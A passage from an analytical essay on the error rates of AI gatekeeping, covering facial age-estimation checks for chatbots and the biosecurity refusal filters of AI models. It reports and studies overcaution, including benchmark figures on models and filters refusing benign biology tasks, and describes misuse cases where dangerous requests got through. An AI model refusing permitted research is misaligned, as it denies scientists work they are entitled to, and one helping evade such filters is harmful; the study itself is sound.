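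Whether to raise the challenge age from 25 to 28 depends on the software. Suppose a service has one million minors and eight million adults, spread evenly over the ages that NIST used, and its minors pass at the average rate for ages 14 to 17. With Regula's software, raising the challenge age would stop about 7,800 more minors and challenge 512,000 more adults, or 66 more adults challenged for each additional minor stopped. The ratio would be 20 with Yoti and only about 3 with Viante. So an operator who thinks that missing a minor is ten times as bad as challenging an adult should raise the challenge age with Viante's software and leave it at 25 with either of the others.

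Nearly all the adults challenged because of the buffer are young. At a challenge age of 25, Regula's software challenges 96% of 18-year-olds and 88% of 20-year-olds. The share of adults challenged depends on who uses the service. If 40% of a chatbot's adult users were between 18 and 24, a perfect estimator would challenge 40% of its adults instead of 13%. Most of them could prove their age with an ID. But young adults are among the most likely to have no driving licence or passport yet, and for those without one the challenge may amount to a refusal.

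Selfies may give worse results than these. Staff at the immigration offices photographed people against a plain background and without glasses. NIST also tested webcam pictures from border crossings, where people often face away from the camera or stand in poor light. On those pictures, Yoti's average error for young adults rose from 3.3 years to 4.3, and Regula's rose from 2.2 to 2.6. A selfie taken in a dim bedroom is probably more like the border pictures. But someone with a phone can try again in better light, which NIST didn't allow for. NIST also didn't test make-up or disguises, which a determined 16-year-old would try.

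The software keeps improving. In February 2026, Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reported record low errors for some groups, including an average error of 2.5 years for South Asian women. In NIST's May update, the lowest rate of minors passing at a challenge age of 25 was 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Some algorithms had lower rates in 2025 on NIST's broader mixes of ages, so the 1.7% probably refers to a harder group and isn't directly comparable to older figures.

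### Errors by sex and region of birth

The averages combine groups with very different error rates. At a challenge age of 25, Regula's software passed about 7% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa, 0.3% of boys born there and none of the Eastern European boys in the sample. With Yoti's latest entry, the figures were 11%, 1.2% and 0.6%. An older entry from the Czech Technical University passed 46% of the East African girls. Most of the algorithms wrongly pass girls more often than boys, but one entry from the Lithuanian company Neurotechnology passed 76% of East African boys and 39% of the girls.

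NIST sorts people by region of birth, as a stand-in for ethnicity, and doesn't measure skin tone from the photographs because, as Hanaoka and colleagues explain, such measurements are unreliable. They also expect the software to react to many other facial features, such as jaw shape or cheekbone height, so a difference between regions can't simply be attributed to skin color.

Among adults, the disadvantage tends to fall on men instead. If an algorithm overestimates the ages of women and girls, more girls get past it, but fewer grown women have to show an ID. NIST's May 2026 results for an algorithm from the company Entrust fit this pattern, with 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men wrongly stopped. An operator could equalize the miss rates by setting a higher challenge age for women, but the gate would then stop more women and would first have to guess each visitor's sex. Better training data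 would avoid that problem. In the meantime, an operator can choose software that does well on the people it serves, since NIST found no single algorithm that was best for every group.

NIST has no comparable test for models like ChatGPT's, which predict age from behavior rather than faces. These models may have their own biases, because sleep, work and writing style also vary between groups. For example, a model might underestimate the age of an adult who is learning English and writes in short, simple sentences, though nobody has published figures that would settle this.

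### What each error does to people

The gravest harm associated with missing a minor is suicide. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* reports that OpenAI announced age prediction after a wave of lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT and other chatbots played a role in teenagers' deaths. A court may find that a chatbot's answers made no difference, but the allegations explain why OpenAI would accept wrongly blocking many adults to avoid missing a minor.

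But recognizing a teenager helps only if the teenage version then handles the conversation better. The gate can prevent only the difference in harm between the two versions, not all the harm of a conversation that goes wrong. Even a perfect age gate does nothing for a suicidal 19-year-old. If OpenAI improved how the ordinary version responds to people in crisis, it would protect that 19-year-old and also reduce the harm to each minor the gate misses.

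Sexual content is a more direct case for the gate, because the same material may be fine for an adult and harmful to a child. When the gate mistakes a child for an adult, the harm depends on what the adult version permits, which is currently much less than OpenAI once planned. It also depends on the alternatives, because a teenager whom ChatGPT blocks can open another chatbot with weaker checks or none.

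For an adult, the loss is usually mild. A novelist may find that ChatGPT tones down a violent scene, and TechRadar imagines someone who asks for a wine pairing and is told they are too young to drink. A selfie often fixes this, but it requires giving up some privacy, a compromise OpenAI has openly called worthwhile. The loss is greater for people who can't pass the check or don't want to take it, because they may stay in the teenage version indefinitely. One adult's irritation is trivial compared with a teenager's death, but each percentage point of error affects 8 million adults, and in some cases the user loses something important, such as a frank conversation about their own history of self-harm.

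Some people lose out even when the gate classifies them correctly. A 16-year-old may need plain information about contraception, sexually transmitted infections or an eating disorder, and may have nobody at home to ask. OpenAI wants ChatGPT for Teens to preserve the ability to learn, but it also applies extra safeguards to the same subjects, including eating disorders, self-harm and sexual content. If those safeguards make the model evasive, the teenager loses useful information even though the classifier made no error. The threshold rule in the previous section left out any harm from correct decisions. The more health information the teenage version withholds, the less there is to gain from identifying another minor. To show how large this harm is, OpenAI would have to report how often the teenage version refuses ordinary health questions, alongside its tests of how well it blocks harmful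 content.

### What Australia has learned

Australia has gone further than most countries in applying age checks to whole populations. Its government commissioned an Age Assurance Technology Trial, which tested products from dozens of suppliers. The final report in 2025 concluded that age checks can work privately and effectively, but that no single method suits every service. A regulator can conclude from this that a ban is technically feasible, but a company choosing a threshold needs a particular product's error rates on the company's own users.

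Since 10 December 2025, large social media platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. In January 2026, the government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This shows that the rule had a large effect, but not how often platforms blocked people who were old enough or missed those who were too young. Some of those accounts may have belonged to people 16 or over, some were probably duplicates or long abandoned, and the count excludes under-16s who kept their accounts.

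An age limit of 16 is also harder to enforce with a buffer than a limit of 18. If a platform requires a face to look at least 19, it will ask most of its 16- to 18-year-olds for more proof of age, even though they are entitled to an account. Many of them have no government ID, and Australian law forbids platforms from accepting only government ID as proof. The platform then has to rely on weaker evidence, such as a parent's word or the account's history, so the buffer is less effective than in a shop that sells alcohol.

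### How accurate the law requires an age check to be

None of the main rules in the UK, the EU, Australia or the United States sets a maximum error rate.

British law comes closest to a real standard. Under the Online Safety Act, services that carry pornography must use checks that are "highly effective" at correctly determining whether or not a user is a child, which covers both errors. In January 2025 the regulator, Ofcom, said these checks should be technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair, but it declined to set a numerical threshold for accuracy. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors on online platforms use similar criteria and add that checks shouldn't be intrusive or discriminatory. Neither Ofcom nor the Commission gives a figure that would settle whether software that passes 7% of East African girls and almost no Eastern European boys meets these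 criteria.

Australia asks for "reasonable steps", and Hanaoka and colleagues list seven American states, including Texas, Louisiana and Utah, whose laws require "reasonable" methods of age verification for social media, adult websites or both. Regulators have good reasons not to set a numerical error limit, because the technology changes every few months and a fixed limit on one set of test photographs might mean little on another. But without a limit to meet, a company can choose its threshold in private, and it has more to fear from letting a child through than from annoying an adult it wrongly blocks.

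Technical standards may eventually fill some of this gap. One part of ISO/IEC 27566, the international standard on age assurance, covers how to benchmark the checks. Biometric Update notes that another part is meant to standardize the terms, and that the Australian trial also contributed to this vocabulary. Shared terms alone would help, because "false positive" can mean a child who gets in or an adult who is kept out.

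Chatbots fit awkwardly into rules that legislators wrote for websites. A pornography site can check age once, on entry, but a chatbot may help with homework in one message and act as a romantic partner in the next. By October 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into how chatbots interact with minors, and Fortune reported that month that state lawmakers were considering tighter rules for digital companions. California had just passed one of the first such laws, which took effect in January 2026. When the operator of a companion chatbot knows that a user is a minor, the law requires it to remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

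A duty that applies only when an operator "knows" a user is a minor sets no standard for finding out, so an operator that never tries to estimate age may know about fewer minors than one that does. By contrast, Australia's online safety regulator registered industry codes in September 2025 that extend age checks to companion chatbots that can produce sexual or self-harm content. Those codes push operators to look for minors, but every operator that does so will also mistake some adults for children.

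## How well do biosecurity filters separate dangerous requests from ordinary research?

Outsiders can study biosecurity filters more easily than ChatGPT's age gate, because they can send the same biology questions to many models and count the refusals. Three teams did this in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused almost none of the harmless questions in one test and more than half in another. Much of the conflict arises because the teams had different ideas about which requests a filter should stop.

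### Provider filters and model refusals

Either the model or the provider's filter can stop a biology request. Developers train the model to decline harmful requests. The filter is separate software that can block a request before the model sees it or cut off the answer partway through. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early Anthropic system with one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. The second updates its score as the answer appears and stops the answer once the score passes a threshold.

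A provider can change or remove such a filter without changing the model. In April 2026, for example, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 that had no biology filter. If a filter wrongly blocks a user, the provider can quickly loosen its threshold, whereas a model that has learned to be too cautious needs retraining. A filter that fires first also blocks the request before the model can work out what the task is for.

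In *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the legitimate research tasks given to GPT-5.5, and the model itself declined only 4%. The 4% may understate how often the model would decline on its own, since it never received the tasks that the filter blocked.

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern at Anthropic. Of 2,223 refusals from four Claude models, 2,218 had safety policy as their main reason. The researchers think a small set of standard messages explains this better than case-by-case reasoning. They therefore attribute the refusals to Anthropic's service as a whole, including any filters, rather than to the models alone.

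### Refusing often and refusing the right things

RefusalBench, which also supplied the matched questions in Mahato's experiments, consists of 47 sets of three prompts. Within a set, only the target changes. For example, the prompts in one set request a protein that binds tightly to a human receptor (benign), to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium (borderline) or to a bacterial toxin (dual-use).

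Fixed rules determine the risk tier. A human protein with no biosecurity flag counts as benign. The borderline tier covers organisms that require the second-highest level of laboratory containment or that the World Health Organization lists as priority pathogens. The dual-use tier covers organisms that require the highest containment, pathogens and toxins on the US government's list of select agents, and proteins that a public database labels as toxins.

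Weidener and colleagues gave each of the 141 prompts to 19 models five times and had other AI models judge the answers. The models' overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The last column below gives Youden's J, which here is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign prompts.

| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | All prompts refused | Youden's J |
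|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 23 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 75.0% | 67 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 30 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 79 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 13 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0 points |

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused the most prompts, but it refused harmless and risky ones at nearly the same rate. A refusal from Kimi is therefore almost no evidence that a request is risky. Grok 4.20, from xAI, ranked seventh by refusal rate but first by J.

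J also depends on which prompts count as dangerous. Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 further prompts that openly ask for help making something more harmful and have no defensive purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused these 96% of the time. Using them in place of the dual-use prompts raises its J from 13 points to 92 but lowers GPT-5.4 Mini's from 38 to 6. The paper mainly uses the dual-use version of J, while the live leaderboard, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, ranks models by the version based on the openly harmful prompts.

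I think the second version better measures whether a model recognises danger, though 15 prompts are very few. The first version penalises a model for helping to design a protein that binds to a toxin, even though such a protein might neutralise the toxin. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't show whether refusals in the borderline and dual-use tiers were justified, which would require experts to review the prompts independently.

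The Claude results also show that refusals can change a lot from one release to the next. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically, but Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that its predecessor had usually answered, 21 of them benign, and didn't stop refusing any. Weidener and colleagues describe this as a step backwards, because the refusal rate for benign prompts more than doubled while the rate for dual-use prompts stayed the same. But the dual-use rate was already 100%, so RefusalBench couldn't have detected an improvement in how well the filter recognises disguised requests. On the leaderboard, the later Opus 4.8 refuses 57% of the benign prompts, although two of the three judges had changed by then.

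Even when the target was a harmless human protein, the four Claude models refused 84% of requests to design an enzyme, compared with 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure. The refusals therefore burden biologists who make new molecules more than those who study existing ones.

In a smaller experiment, the team added an instruction saying that the user was a credentialed biomedical researcher doing approved work. The two Claude models tested this way still refused every borderline and dual-use prompt. Anthropic has good reason to ignore such a statement, since anyone can type it, but honest researchers then need another way to prove who they are.

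All five authors work at Applied Scientific Intelligence. Their paper is mainly about choosing a model to run automated protein-design pipelines, in which one refusal can stop the whole job, so they have a practical reason to care about wrongful blocks. The prompts cover only protein design, so the results may not carry over to fields such as epidemiology.

### Questions near the boundary

SecureBio's main concern is the opposite error. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote the 542 prompts in its test, which Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, sort into three tiers:

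- 249 prompts seek information that could contribute to a catastrophe. Models should refuse them for all general users.
- 149 prompts concern dual-use research. Models should refuse them for the public but answer verified scientists.
- 144 prompts are harmless, and models should always answer them.

For *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, SecureBio ran 52 models ten times on every prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest, refusing 96.4% of the 398 prompts in the first two tiers, but it answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, the lowest share of any model. At the other extreme, DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of the prompts it should have refused. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, so the paper calls wrongful refusal "a minority failure mode".

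That description is based on a count of models, and many of the 52 barely filter biology. A model that answers nearly everything will rarely refuse a harmless question, but that isn't evidence that filters are precise. Wrongful refusals were common among the strictest models. Models between these extremes better support SecureBio's optimism. GPT-5.4, for example, refused 73% of the prompts it should have refused and still answered about 98% or more of the harmless ones.

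Sonnet 4.6's wrongful refusals clustered near the boundary of risk. Marshall and colleagues deliberately placed 10 of their 24 harmless topics near that boundary, and each topic had six prompts. The boundary prompts include questions about how to tell antibodies produced by a vaccine from those produced by an infection. Sonnet 4.6 refused about 34 of the 144 harmless prompts. If all 34 were among the 60 boundary prompts, it refused more than half of them. The same model would have scored much better on a test with fewer boundary topics.

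SecureBio sees these refusals as misjudgements of borderline requests, which a clearer definition of dangerous knowledge could reduce. That seems right, but many people who work on infectious diseases deal with borderline topics every day, so an error rate that is low across biology as a whole can still be high for a public health laboratory.

Some refusals that BioTIER counts as correct would be wrongful blocks in the sense used here. Its 149 dual-use prompts make up 37% of those that models should refuse, but SecureBio itself wants verified scientists to get answers to them. They include requests for templates for laboratory biosafety paperwork, which might help someone obtain controlled materials. BioTIER counts refusing such a request as correct no matter who is asking.

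The misses clustered too. A single topic, which the team does not name, accounted for 42% to 45% of the prompts that the four strictest models answered but should have refused.

Scores also changed quickly. On 2 July 2026, a few weeks after the first runs, Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models:

| Model | Should-refuse prompts refused, first run | Should-refuse prompts refused, July |
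|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Gemini's jump coincided with a shift to refusals by the provider's filter, which accounted for none in the first run and nearly all in July. The share of harmless prompts that each of the four models answered changed by only about two points, so Google may have caught many more dangerous requests while refusing few additional harmless ones. The harmless prompts may also have been too easy to reveal an increase in mistaken refusals, and RefusalBench's benign protein-design tasks would be a good way to check. Because filters change, a buyer who compares two models using figures from different months may be relying on results for filters that are no longer in use.

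The team tested only single questions, without follow-ups, and didn't test other languages or deliberate attempts to get past the safeguards. It also counted any substantive answer as a miss, even if it was wrong and would have helped nobody. Sentinel Bio, Coefficient Giving and several AI firms helped fund the work. According to the paper, the funders had no part in the design or analysis and didn't review the manuscript before submission.

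### Antivenom and toxin

Wintermute and colleagues tested models as agents, which work through a task in several steps and can use software tools. Fourteen experts wrote 61 "Routine" tasks based on published research and 46 fictional "Red-Team" tasks that conceal a hazard. The team tested 16 configurations, each pairing a model with a harness (the software that gives the model its tools), and repeated every task three times.

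In one pair of test tasks, the Routine task is a request for small proteins, of the kind researchers look for when they develop antivenom, that would bind to a toxin from cobra venom. The Red-Team task is a request for help producing a protein that turns out to be a toxin. Only the antivenom request contains the word "toxin", so a filter that reacts to alarming words would block it and let the dangerous request through. To get both right, the system has to work out what the protein in the second request does.

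Refusal rates ran from 7% to 74% on legitimate (Routine) tasks and from 1% to 62% on dangerous (Red-Team) tasks. Nearly every configuration refused the legitimate tasks more often than the dangerous ones, so it separated them worse than chance (its Youden's J was negative). The gap widened with the level of laboratory containment the work would require, at least up to the second-highest level. Most of the refusals came from provider filters.

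Configurations that refused more Routine tasks also refused more Red-Team tasks, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues infer that surface wording triggers both kinds of refusal. The correlation alone doesn't establish this, since one excellent classifier run at 16 different thresholds would also refuse more tasks of both kinds at the stricter settings. The negative J is stronger evidence, because a filter that classified requests by their biology shouldn't refuse antivenom work more often than toxin production.

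But this result comes partly from how the team designed the test. The Routine tasks are full of words such as "pathogen", and the people who wrote the Red-Team tasks tried to avoid them. The scores therefore measure how filters perform when the wording is misleading, and filters probably do better on ordinary traffic. The misleading cases still matter, because people with harmful aims have an obvious reason to hide them.

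The researchers hope that models can do better by reasoning about a task before deciding. In a second version of the test, they told models that a task might raise a biosecurity concern and asked whether to accept it. GPT-5.5 and Grok models then correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the Red-Team tasks, compared with 13% when they simply received the task. The gain was small, and the researchers call it preliminary because the filters had already blocked so many tasks. In one configuration, GPT-5.5 itself also refused 20% of the Routine tasks, compared with the 4% reported when it was simply asked to do the work. The warning may have made it more likely to refuse tasks of every kind.

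*Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* was written mainly by staff at LatchBio, which ran the test on its own platform, and American Wetware. Both companies have reason to want fewer refusals. The paper criticises "refusal-first" behaviour and quotes one of its authors, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, as saying of his work with AI that "my daily experience is one of frustration". Only two of the 107 tasks are public. Keeping the rest private is sensible, given what some of them contain, but it means outsiders can't check how routine the tasks labelled Routine are.

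A later LatchBio test, *BioSecBench-Function* by Wang, Xu and colleagues, suggests that the problem outlasted the models of early 2026. The team gave newer models 111 tasks that involve interpreting published data on viruses, bacteria and toxins. OpenAI's configurations refused 31.4% of attempts, Anthropic's 24.6%, Google's 3.9% and xAI's 0.68%. Claude Opus 5 refused about 17% of attempts in Anthropic's own Claude Code and about 9% in another harness, so two scientists who pay for the same model may get different access. The team notes that refusing was sometimes correct, because several tasks come from dual-use work.

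### Why the tests disagree

A model's refusal rate on harmless requests can vary widely between tests. GPT-5.5 refused at most about 2% of BioTIER's harmless questions, 44% of BioSecBench-Refusal's Routine tasks and 58% of RefusalBench's benign prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 21% of BioTIER's harmless prompts and 77% of RefusalBench's.

One explanation is that agent tasks involve more steps. BioTIER's harmless prompts are mostly short, and many ask about concepts, so a filter has one chance to make a mistake on each. An agent may take dozens of steps, and a refusal at any of them can end the task. If a filter had an independent 2% chance of wrongly refusing each step, and any refusal ended the task, a 20-step task would fail 33% of the time.

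Length can't be the whole explanation, because RefusalBench also consists of single questions, and GPT-5.5 refused more of its benign prompts than of BioSecBench-Refusal's multi-step tasks. The kind of help requested seems to matter more. A laboratory design resembles the practical help that filters are meant to withhold, while an explanation of how a virus enters a cell is easy to allow.

The teams also disagree about what a model ought to allow. Wintermute and colleagues count a task as Routine if it comes from published research, and they point out that a model refusing such work would be stricter than scientific journals. Marshall and colleagues would reserve much hands-on work with pathogens for verified scientists, even where the methods are well known. A model that refused to help an unverified user engineer a virus by a published method could therefore be marked wrong in Wintermute's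 test and right in Marshall's. Similarly, refusing a request about proteins that bind to toxins counts as a correct detection in RefusalBench's main measure but as a block on legitimate research in BioSecBench-Refusal.

The argument from publication is partly right, since blocking information that anyone can look up does little good. But an agent that carries out a published method, or explains why someone's attempt failed, provides more help than the paper alone. Wintermute and colleagues also say the Routine tasks are not "perfectly safe" and don't claim that a good agent would accept all of them. They treat the refusal rate as a measure of strictness, which each developer may set differently.

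BioTIER gives the more relevant estimate of wrongful blocks for students or patients with general questions. The other two tests better match the requests of working biologists who want help with experiments, and the rates of wrongful blocks in those tests are much higher.

Some of the disagreement remains unexplained. Kimi K2.6 refused almeverything in RefusalBench, but in BioTIER it refused fewer than 30% of the prompts it was supposed to refuse and answered nearly all the harmless ones. Perhaps it refuses protein design prompts more often than prompts on other subjects, or perhaps the two teams used hosting services with different filters. I wouldn't rely heavily on either score for Kimi until someone runs both tests through the same service in the same week.

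### Refusals as a share of all traffic

AI companies often report refusals as a share of all user requests, which produces far smaller numbers. In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues reported that classifiers aimed at chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report a refusal rate of 0.05% for a newer Anthropic system that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They ran it on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which a system records what it would have refused without affecting users. They compare the 0.05% with the older 0.38%, a fall of nearly 90%. But they also list a rate of 0.073% for the previous generation among the systems evaluated in the new paper, and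 the fall from that rate is about a third.

An overall rate of one refusal in 2,000 requests is negligible for most users, but it can understate how often biologists are refused. Most users never ask about pathogens or toxins, so their requests enlarge the denominator without adding many refusals. A biologist's refusal rate therefore depends on how much of the traffic resembles hers. The table below uses invented traffic shares and assumes, as an extreme case, that every refusal falls on biology research.

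| Biology research as a share of all requests | Share of biology research refused |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 50% |

A refusal rate of 0.05% across all traffic could mean that biologists hardly notice the filter or that it stops half their work. Some of the refusals will be correct, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the overall rate of wrongful blocks, but it is a poor guide to the rate for any one group.

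Two classifiers with the same overall refusal rate can place different burdens on scientists. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic compared classifiers by setting each one's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of general chatbot conversations. One component of their new system, which uses the model's internal activity instead of the text, did well at that setting but flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The team gives no figure for the difference, and the finished system combines this component with a separate classifier, which may reduce the problem.

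Anthropic reported an 85% cut in Fable 5's biology fallbacks, but that figure alone doesn't show what share of biology requests still triggers one. If the filter had previously stopped nearly all of these requests, it might still stop about 15%.

The benchmarks can't show how often filters wrongly block biologists' requests, because their designers chose how many easy and difficult prompts to include. Only the companies know what biologists actually ask. A company could draw a random sample of biology requests, including those its filter allowed, and have independent experts judge which ones it should have answered. It could then publish the wrongful-block rate for each field, so that virologists wouldn't have to rely on an overall rate based mostly on other people's emails and code.

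## What is lost when a biology request is wrongly blocked or wrongly answered?

Even if companies published error rates for every field of biology, those rates wouldn't measure how much harm each error does. A student whose question about mitochondria goes to a slightly weaker model loses almost nothing, while a team designing a drug could lose weeks. The harm from wrongly answered requests varies even more, because most would do none and a very few might help someone start an outbreak. Claude Fable 5 is a good test case because Anthropic knowingly blocked far too much biology at first and later publicly explained what it had changed.

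### Why Anthropic launched with almost all biology blocked

Anthropic's filters had long covered a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said it was no longer relying on a narrow filter because it worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, a model beat specialised protein software at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic hadn't trained it for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

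Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, at that time Claude Opus 4.8. It said the alternative was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it built a more precise filter. It told Fortune (Goldman, 2026) that it had expected to block some benign requests at first but wanted to make the model generally available as soon as it safely could.

This is a good defence of the launch date. If Anthropic had waited, biologists would have kept using Opus 4.8, which they mostly got after the launch anyway, and programmers and accountants would also have had to wait for the new model. It is a weaker defence of the filter's breadth. A precise filter takes time to build and test, but school biology is presumably among the easiest topics to exempt, and it stayed blocked until 6 August, except while a US export control order kept the model offline.

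Some of the filter's breadth was a deliberate safety margin. Anthropic places requests on a line from clearly benign to clearly harmful and sets the filter's boundary well inside the benign part, so it also stops requests that are very likely harmless. Under the threshold rule, a margin like this is justified whenever a miss would do far more damage than a wrongful block. The margin also catches some dangerous requests disguised as ordinary research. The August update narrowed the margin but kept it. Anthropic doesn't publish the margin's width as a probability, so nobody outside the company can work out the implied ratio of harm from a miss to harm from a wrongful block.

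### What the 85% figure leaves out

After the August update, Fable 5 could answer many more questions about lab results, symptoms and basic biology, and help doctors and nurses more with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic said the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

In August, Anthropic described the 85% improvement as a fall in all biology-related fallbacks. In September, it described the improvement as a fall in how often the filter fires on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, which is a different quantity. If the August description is right and the mix of questions stayed the same, questions that still fall back made up at most about 15% of the old total. A virologist whose questions nearly all belong to that 15% may have noticed no change.

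Neither description covers misses. Suppose the old filter diverted 100,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and the new one diverts 15,000. The reduction is 85% whether the new filter still catches all ten dangerous requests or lets all ten through. Anthropic gave no miss rate for either version, so the update could have made misses more common, or less common if the retraining helped enough.

The arrangement has stayed in place through the release of two newer models. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* still describes a filter that sends many biology queries to Opus 5. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, against 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, the version for vetted users. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The loss is small when averaged over many scientific tasks, but it could be large in a single field.

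### The critics' case

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions across all users and subjects. But the testing firm Vals AI found that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Silicon Canals reports that when journalists asked Fable 5 about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and basic cancer mechanisms, it passed the questions to Opus 4.8. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained that the word "cancer" alone triggered the filter, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*.

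Some researchers couldn't use the model even for work that involved no biology question. Silicon Canals describes a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, who found that the filter fired almost as soon as a new coding session began. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the filter checks everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier chats. A folder of epidemiology code might therefore be enough to trigger it. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* adds that some sessions stopped mid-task.

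Nobody seems to have measured how much research the filter delayed, but Anthropic's own results suggest that the loss could be considerable. Its protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5. With Mythos 5.1, nearly half of the proteins the model designed bound to their targets, compared with a typical 10 to 15%. At that rate, a laboratory has to test about two designs to find one that binds, instead of seven to ten.

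An anonymous biologist makes a broader attack in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post written while Fable 5 was offline. (The post's sponsor, Mechanize, builds training environments for AI labs.) The biologist complains that the filter blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework, and argues that Anthropic overstates the danger:

- Biology advances through slow experiments, so even a very intelligent model can't reason its way to a new drug or a new weapon.
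- Abilities grow gradually, which gives governments time to respond to real evidence.
- Outsiders can't inspect the tests behind Anthropic's risk claims. In a public Anthropic biology benchmark, the biologist found apparent errors, including a question about a "human organ" whose data contain mouse genes.

The benchmark errors are a good reason to want outside checks, but they could have made Anthropic's risk estimates too low as easily as too high. The argument about slow experiments also weakens the biologist's complaint. If laboratory work limits what a weapon builder can do with a brilliant model, it also limits what a drug developer can do, so the filter hinders medicine less than the post suggests. Yet the post says frontier models could save millions of lives. Anyone who believes the benefits could be that large needs a further argument for why the harms would be small.

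### Five cases of worrying research

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. The scientists worked in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. This is what happened, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026):

| Research | What the filter did |
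|---|---|
| Grant application for altering the chikungunya virus, including its ability to spread and to evade immunity | Blocked the requests |
| Planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Blocked the work on stronger models, so the researcher used weak ones |
| Grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable immune defences | Let the requests through |
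| Atlas of venom molecules, with software to optimise them | Mostly let the requests through |
| Redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Mostly let the requests through |

The New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* is accurate in that Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the filter itself had stopped little or nothing in three of the five cases. Even the chikungunya project continued after the first bans, and Claude later helped edit some of the project's papers.

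Anthropic had built the filter on those models to keep novices from making known weapons, so the venom and toxin cases, which involved experienced scientists working on new compounds, weren't misses by its own standard. Anthropic's definition of a false positive also excludes legitimate dual-use research. A filter could therefore work as its designers intended and still turn away a vaccine researcher and assist a weapons programme.

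Nobody has established that any of the five projects was a weapons programme. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm, and The New York Times reports that it withheld their names partly because it was unsure of their aims. The orthopoxvirus application was for work to weaken a virus, but knowing which gene disables a defence could also help someone strengthen a virus. The venom project was meant to find painkillers and antidepressants, but its atlas also covered molecules that act on targets linked to paralysis. Part of the suspicion about the chikungunya project came from the plan to do the work at a military institute.

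Scientists may not know what their own work is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. If investigators can't determine a project's purpose after reading weeks of messages, a filter that checks a single request is unlikely to do so.

The cases are also weak evidence about Fable 5, because none of them involved a Fable or Mythos model. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate a miss rate. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A filter that stopped all biology would therefore have stopped mostly harmless work, even among users whom Anthropic considers especially worrying.

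### How much help does a model give?

The harm from wrongly answering a request depends on how much the answer adds to what the person could already do, which researchers call uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this in a laboratory by randomly assigning 153 novices to work with or without AI models on tasks based on a viral genetics workflow. The novices with AI did about 1.4 times as well on a typical task, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling. Hardly anyone in either group completed all the core tasks.

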